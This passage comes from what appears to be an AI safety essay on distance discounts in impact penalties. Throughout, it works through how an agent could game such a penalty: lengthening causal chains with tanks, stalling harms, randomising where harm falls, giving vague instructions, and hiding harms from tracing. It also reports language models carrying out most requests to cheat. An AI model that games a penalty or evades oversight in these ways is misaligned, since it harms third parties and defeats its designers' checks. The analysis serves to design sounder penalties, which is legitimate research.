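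The added safety lowered the pass rate. At the 5% target, 14.3% of the chosen solutions passed the project's tests, compared with 29.0% when the method always chose the most thorough solution and 12.0% when it always chose the safe default.

This improves considerably on trial and error, but it tunes the penalty's overall weight, not how the penalty changes with distance. It also adjusts slowly when harm is delayed. If the result of each decision can take up to D rounds to appear, the guaranteed limit on the rate of harm after round t is higher by D/(t + 1). Overman and Bayati rightly call this addition temporary, since it shrinks toward zero. But if an agent places one order a day and learns of the harm two years later, D is 730. After 20 years, the delay would still add 10 percentage points to the limit, so a target of 5% would at best guarantee a rate below about 15%.

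### Fitting a discount to human judgments

None of these methods takes its discount from data on how people attribute responsibility. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that human feedback could help decide how much each possible state of the world matters. The agent would learn from this feedback how bad it is to lose a fishery, but not whether the loss matters less when it comes four causal links or two years after the agent's action.

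A study to set a discount would need to vary the number of links, the elapsed time and the probability separately. Participants could read about an AI agent whose order leads to the same harm through one, two, four or eight links, after a day, two years or twenty years. The researchers would state the probability of the whole chain and what the agent knew, so that participants did not have to infer them from the length of the story. The chains would need to vary widely in length because adding a single link had only small effects in the experiments by Cheung and colleagues.

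The question should concern the choice itself, since ratings of blame depend on who else was involved. Researchers could ask how much the factory would have to save before the order was acceptable. If participants would accept a certain loss of 100 units in return for a saving of 51, the loss has a weight of 0.51 for them. The researchers could then fit the weights w to an equation such as

ln w = −a(n − 1) − bt + c ln p

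where n is the number of links, t is the delay in years and p is the probability of the harm. A discount of 0.8 per link corresponds to an a of 0.22. If only the expected loss matters to people, a and b should be zero and c should be 1. Moore's view predicts that a will be above zero even when the harm is certain.

Some participants should also read the same chain described in twice the detail. If their answers change, the value of a reflects how the chain is described rather than the chain itself. The researchers should also test the fitted equation on new stories, since several earlier results held in one story but not in others.

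Even a discount that passed both checks would only reflect what people accept on behalf of a factory. The fishery's owners might accept a much smaller discount, so the researchers should ask the same question of participants who imagine themselves downstream.

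## Whether a discount rewards acting through long chains

So far the chain from the order to the closed fishery has had a fixed length, and the designers have only had to decide how much its last event should count. But if distance lowers the penalty, an agent may be able to do the same harm through a longer chain and lose less reward for it.

### The price of a detour

Suppose the purchasing agent also has to get rid of the factory's used solvent. Piping it straight into the fishery's water would save 60 units over safe disposal but close the fishery, a loss of 100 units. This harm is one link away, so a discount of 0.8 for each link after the first leaves the penalty at the full 100 units. Piping the waste would leave the agent 40 units worse off, so it chooses safe disposal.

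The agent could instead run the pipe through a row of tanks, each of which overflows into the next. Every tank adds a link, multiplies the penalty by 0.8 and costs 5 units to build. More generally, if the direct harm carries a penalty P, and each extra link multiplies the penalty by d and costs c to arrange, a detour of n extra links pays when

P(1 − dⁿ) > nc

The left side is the penalty the agent avoids, and the right side is what it spends on the detour. The fishery loses the same 100 units in every row of the table.

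| Tanks | Penalty | Cost of the tanks | Total cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 3 | 51 | 15 | 66 |
| 5 | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| 9 | 13 | 45 | 58 |
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

Seven tanks are best, because the seventh lowers the penalty by 5.2 units, slightly more than its price, and an eighth would lower it by only 4.2. With seven, the agent gives up about 56 units to save 60, so it builds the pipe. The factory has spent 35 units on tanks whose only purpose is to lengthen the chain.

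The first link reduces the penalty by P(1 − d), here 20 units, and each later link reduces it by less. If building a tank lowered the agent's score by more than 20 units, the agent would therefore build none. For an agent that works through software, however, an extra step may lower the score by almost nothing. If links don't lower the score at all, the agent can bring the penalty as close to zero as it likes by adding more of them.

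The agent also gains most from detours when the harm is worst. If the pipe did 1,000 units of damage, the agent would do best with 17 tanks, and the tanks and the penalty would together come to about 107 units. The harm is ten times as large, but this total is less than twice as large. In both cases the agent adds tanks until another would cut the penalty by less than 5 units, which leaves a penalty of between 20 and 25 units however large the harm is.

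The same inequality applies to a discount for elapsed time. If the factor is 0.8 a year and storing the waste costs 5 units a year, the agent does best by storing it for seven years and then releasing it.

### Links that can fail

The tanks in this example always overflow as planned. If each one overflowed only eight times in ten, seven tanks would lower the chance of closing the fishery to 21%. The expected loss would then be 21 units, the same as the penalty. The agent would still prefer the long route, but the tanks would now reduce the expected loss as much as they reduced the penalty.

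The incentive disappears completely if the agent's gain depends on the harm. Say the factory's owner wants the fishery closed because he could then take over its water rights, worth 60 units. With unreliable tanks, each link reduces the gain and the penalty in the same proportion. The agent's expected score is

(60 − 100) · 0.8ⁿ − 5n

which is negative for any number of tanks, so the agent leaves the fishery alone. With tanks that never fail, it would keep the whole gain of 60 units, incur a penalty of 21, pay 35 for the tanks and come out 4 units ahead.

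A discount is therefore safe only while d equals the real probability that a link holds. If that probability is q, the expected harm is (q/d)ⁿ times the penalty. Suppose the agent maintains the tanks so well that each works 99% of the time. After seven tanks, the expected loss is 93 units but the penalty is still 21, less than a quarter of the loss.

Agents have reason to create this gap. A blocked tank would send the waste back into the factory, so the agent would keep the tanks clear. It can also choose among links that already exist. If half of them always hold and the rest hold 60% of the time, a factor of 0.8 is right on average, but an agent that needs its plan to work will pick the links that always hold. Designers who estimate the factor from accidents will therefore set it too low for plans.

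A penalty on expected loss doesn't have this fault, because it uses the probabilities of the chain the agent has chosen. Improving each tank from 80% to 99% would raise the penalty from 21 units to 93.

### Causing butterfly effects on purpose

Exempting an effect from the penalty is the steepest discount possible. Krakovna warns that an agent might then cause butterfly effects on purpose. The agent would have to be able to predict those effects. This could happen if the designers based the exemption on what their own model can predict and the agent's model was better.

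In the earlier weather example, an agent whose measurements were a thousand times more accurate than the designers' could forecast about ten days further ahead. Judging the agent by the designers' model would exempt any effects it caused in those extra ten days as unpredictable, even though the agent had predicted them.

An agent could also make it unpredictable where a harm will fall. Suppose the designers ignore any effect with a probability below 20%, and the agent sends a shipment of waste to one of ten rivers at random. Each river has a fishery worth 100 units, which the waste would close. Each fishery has only a 10% chance of closing, so the penalty is zero, even though one fishery is certain to close. The expected loss is still 100 units, 10 for each of the ten fisheries, so the random choice would not change a penalty based on expected loss.

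The easiest solution Krakovna sees is to restrict how well the agent can model the effects of its actions, which she admits would make it less useful. This restriction would also make the agent worse at foreseeing ordinary harms, such as the closure of the fishery. Designers could instead exempt an effect only if the agent's forecast shows no change in that effect's probability. The exemption would then no longer cover effects the agent can aim at, but designers would need access to the forecast.

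### Idle turns in language-model agents

It is uncertain whether AI agents would learn to take detours, but there is evidence that training with a discount changes how many steps they take. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where a task might be to move one alarm and switch off the others. A run could last up to 50 turns. After each turn, the researchers reran the checks that decide whether the task is complete and rewarded the turn for any progress.

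They prove what happens when an agent inserts a turn that changes nothing. Every later reward arrives one turn later, so the return, meaning the discounted total of rewards from a given turn onward, falls for the inserted turn's predecessors by

(1 − γ)D

Here D is the discounted value of everything after the inserted turn. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, each idle turn reduces that value by 5%. Ma and colleagues call this reduction a length tax.

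The agents learned to avoid the discount by finishing in fewer turns. With γ at 0.95, runs were 9% shorter for a model with 4 billion parameters and 20% shorter for one with 9 billion, compared with a standard method that gives every turn in a run the same credit. The agents also dropped needed steps. On hard tasks, the larger model took about 24 turns and succeeded 9.8% of the time with the discount, compared with about 31 turns and 19.4% without it.

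The proof also holds when D is negative, in which case an idle turn raises the return. If only a penalty of 100 units is still to come, D is −100 and an idle turn adds 5 units to the return. If a reward of 60 is also still to come, D is −40 and the idle turn adds only 2. The agent therefore does best to collect the reward first and then stall. Fourteen idle turns would roughly halve the discounted penalty.

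This assumes that the designers deduct the penalty when the harm occurs and that the agent can postpone the harm. The reversal is also an inference, because Ma and colleagues did not study penalties for side effects. The algebra is certain, but nobody trained an agent in this experiment to see whether it would stall.

There are reasons to expect a discount to have a weaker effect than the one they found. Almost any successful run can be a little shorter, so training has many chances to reward brevity. To learn to postpone a harm, an agent would have to cause it repeatedly after different delays, and it would often score better by not causing the harm at all. But the agent would not need to understand the discount or plan around it, because training would reinforce the runs in which the harm came later, whatever had delayed it.

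### Passing the decision to someone else

Experiments with people provide more direct evidence. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The researchers argue that people may delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behavior.

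Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much punishment people could avoid in this way. In their game, player A divides 20 points among four people. A fair split gives everyone 5 points, and an unfair one gives 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A can also pass the decision to B, who earns the same as A either way. One of the other two players can then spend 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the others.

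When A chose the unfair split directly, A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When A added a link to the chain by delegating the choice to B, and B chose the same split, A lost an average of 1.31 points, 69% less, and B lost 3.96.

The A players responded to this by delegating more often, with the share rising from 17% when punishment was impossible to 56% when it was possible. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one directly. When another group played the game ten times, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

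The 1.31 points apply only when B did not choose the fair split. When B did, A lost almost nothing. A had therefore already benefited from the chance that B would choose fairly, so that chance does not seem to justify any of this leniency.

This is clearer in a version where A could delegate to a die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. After an unfair roll, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that split directly. If the players had adjusted only for probability, A would have lost the full 4.64 after an unfair roll, because A already escaped punishment after most fair rolls. Reducing the punishment by another third resembles applying a distance discount to an expected loss, which already accounts for probability. But a player who cares about intentions could defend the reduction, since A had accepted only a 40% risk of the unfair split.

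Other experiments removed the intermediary's power to prevent the unfair result. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) describes one in which a first player could either keep up to $10 instead of sharing it with a poorer player, or sell a third person the right to divide the money. First players who kept all $10 lost an average of $5.22 to a punisher, compared with $4.30 for those who sold the right for $10, which left nothing for the poorer player.

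That is 18% less punishment for the same result. The reduction depended on the size of the profit, though. For a profit of $7, the two punishments were almost identical, at $2.03 and $2.02. A variant framed around taking money instead of keeping it showed no significant reduction. According to Coffman, an intermediary reduces punishment because it distances the wrongdoer from the outcome. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) similarly reports that people who made a selfish choice through an intermediary were punished less and earned more than those who acted directly, even though the intermediary could not make the outcome fair.

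But delegation did not make unfair results much more common in the game that Bartling and Fischbacher studied. When punishment was possible, 38% of groups ended with the unfair split if A could not delegate and 39% if A could. The leniency did little harm because the extra link in the chain was unreliable: 60% of the B players who received the decision chose the fair split. If all of those B players had been selfish and the A players had behaved the same way, 72% of groups would have ended with the unfair split.

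AI agents may be more reliable in this sense. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls that paid one cent for every spot reported. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Other participants had to delegate the reports to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

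| How participants delegated | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No delegation | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose the data used to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Delegating with explicit rules lowered honesty by about 20 percentage points. Delegating by setting a goal lowered it by another 60, although the machine stood between the participant and the report in both cases. The number of links therefore cannot explain most of the decline. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction makes cheating easier because people don't have to say they want the machine to cheat.

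They also compared human and machine agents that received written requests to cheat as much as possible. People carried out about 25% to 40% of these requests, even though refusing cost them money. Machines carried out about 60% in a task about taxes and 95% in the die-roll task. The machines were language models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates may not apply to current models.

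The comparison still shows that a discount suited to one intermediary could be wrong for another. A factor of 0.4 might be fair for a human who usually refuses, but for a machine that complies 95% of the time it would understate the expected harm by more than half. The same problem arises when an AI agent acts through other agents.

Another difference that matters for the purchasing agent is whether the punishment moves to someone else. When A delegated in the game, punishment mostly moved to B, and the two together lost 5.27 points instead of 5.02. When a discount removes 79 units from the penalty for a pipe with seven tanks, no one else receives that penalty, because tanks and rivers do not lose reward.

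### Moving hazardous work to small firms

Companies can have such an incentive without any rule that discounts distance. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, study hazards such as workplace exposure to dangerous substances, where disease may appear long afterwards and damages are very large. A company can reduce its liability by leaving the dangerous stage of production to a separate firm.

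If workers later win damages of 100 units and the separate firm has assets of only 10, they can collect no more than 10 from it. The firm may also have closed before anyone falls ill. The larger company then avoids most of the penalty because of one extra link in the chain and a long delay.

Ringleb and Wiggins tested this idea with a statistical analysis of small firms entering the U.S. economy between 1967 and 1980. In a book chapter with the same title, they report that changing liability rules were linked to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. They suggest that moving hazardous work in this way may be a significant problem.

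This is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments, because new small firms may appear for other reasons and counting them doesn't show who used to do their work. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state laws that make polluters liable for releases, finds a more mixed pattern. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. The study also finds that strict liability made pollution releases less frequent and less severe, so the laws were useful even if some firms could avoid liability.

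### Foresight, intention and outcome

Designers could keep a discount but withdraw it whenever the agent foresaw the harm, or only when it intended the harm. They could also drop the discount and base the penalty on the outcome, whatever route led to it. The table shows how each rule would treat the closure of the fishery through seven reliable tanks.

| Why the agent uses the tanks | Full weight if foreseen | Full weight if intended | Outcome only |
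|---|---|---|---|
| To dispose of waste at a lower penalty, knowing that the fishery will close | 100 | 21 | 100 |
| To close the fishery for its owner | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Out of a habit that training reinforced, with no forecast of the harm | 21 | 21 | 100 |

The rule about foresight covers planned detours because the agent must have compared the routes to find the best one. To apply the rule, designers need to know what the agent predicted. They might examine its forecasts or written reasoning, but written reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision. In the last row, there is no prediction to find. The rule would also reward an agent for not looking ahead, unless the rule extended to effects the agent should have foreseen.

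If designers followed this rule consistently, a discount would make little difference. A penalty that they calculate from the agent's forecast includes only effects that the agent has foreseen, so all of them would count at full weight. The discount would apply only to effects that somebody else predicted or that were discovered afterwards.

The rule about intention follows a legal maxim that intended consequences are never too remote. It explains why distance seemed irrelevant to the guilt of the woman who mailed poisoned candy from California. But it fits poorly with Moore's theory, because intending a result does not reduce the number of events that lead to it. If remoteness depended only on how much causation had weakened, a murderer could be too remote from the death she planned to be held responsible for it.

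For an AI agent, however, intention is too narrow a test. In the first row of the table, the agent's goal is to dispose of the waste, and it builds the tanks to reduce its penalty. The fishery's closure is an unintended side effect, which is what an impact penalty is supposed to prevent.

Designers would also need to know the agent's aims, which are harder to establish than its forecasts. One test is to simulate the same plan without the harm, so that the waste drains away safely. If the agent still chose the pipe, the closure was a side effect, but if it didn't, the closure was part of the aim. Designers could test for the detour in a similar way, by removing the discount and checking whether the agent still chose the tanks. This would work for an agent that plans afresh each time, but one that had learned to use tanks in training might keep building them without the discount.

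Both rules might also encourage vague instructions. In the die-roll experiment, people cheated much more when they could set a goal without spelling out the dishonesty. Similarly, an agent that gets the full penalty only for harms it explicitly predicted or chose could score better by giving broad instructions to whatever carries out its plan.

A penalty based on the outcome avoids these questions. The penalty for the closure is 100 units whether there are no tanks or seven, so each tank only leaves the agent 5 units worse off. If the tanks are unreliable, the average penalty falls by as much as the average harm. Designers do not need to know what the agent believed or wanted, only what it did and what would have happened otherwise.

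The choice of comparison still matters. Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure that divides responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair result. The measure assigns no responsibility to chance events, so someone who raises that probability by delegating to a die is fully responsible if the roll produces the unfair result. Applied to the tanks, such a rule would hold the agent responsible for the whole closure.

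But they measure the increase in probability from what people expected before anyone acted. If everyone expects A to delegate, delegating doesn't raise the probability, so A has no responsibility for the result. An agent that always took detours would escape responsibility in the same way. An inaction baseline prevents this, because the fishery stays open if the agent does nothing, however often it has built such pipes before.

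A penalty for actual outcomes also depends on tracing the harm back to the agent. Suppose the penalty is 100 units at full weight, but investigators working backwards from the fishery have an 80% chance of finding each successive tank. With seven tanks, they reach the agent 21% of the time, so its expected penalty is 21 units. The detour then benefits the agent as much as it did under the discount.

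Designers could compensate by raising the penalty. If they trace only 21% of such harms, a penalty of about 477 units would restore the expected penalty to 100. But they would have to know how often they fail to trace a harm, which may depend on how well the agent hides it. They could avoid having to trace harms afterwards by calculating the penalty when the agent acts, using a forecast that the agent does not control. That forecast would have to cover the waste's path through all seven tanks, so it would need to extend at least as far ahead as the agent can plan.
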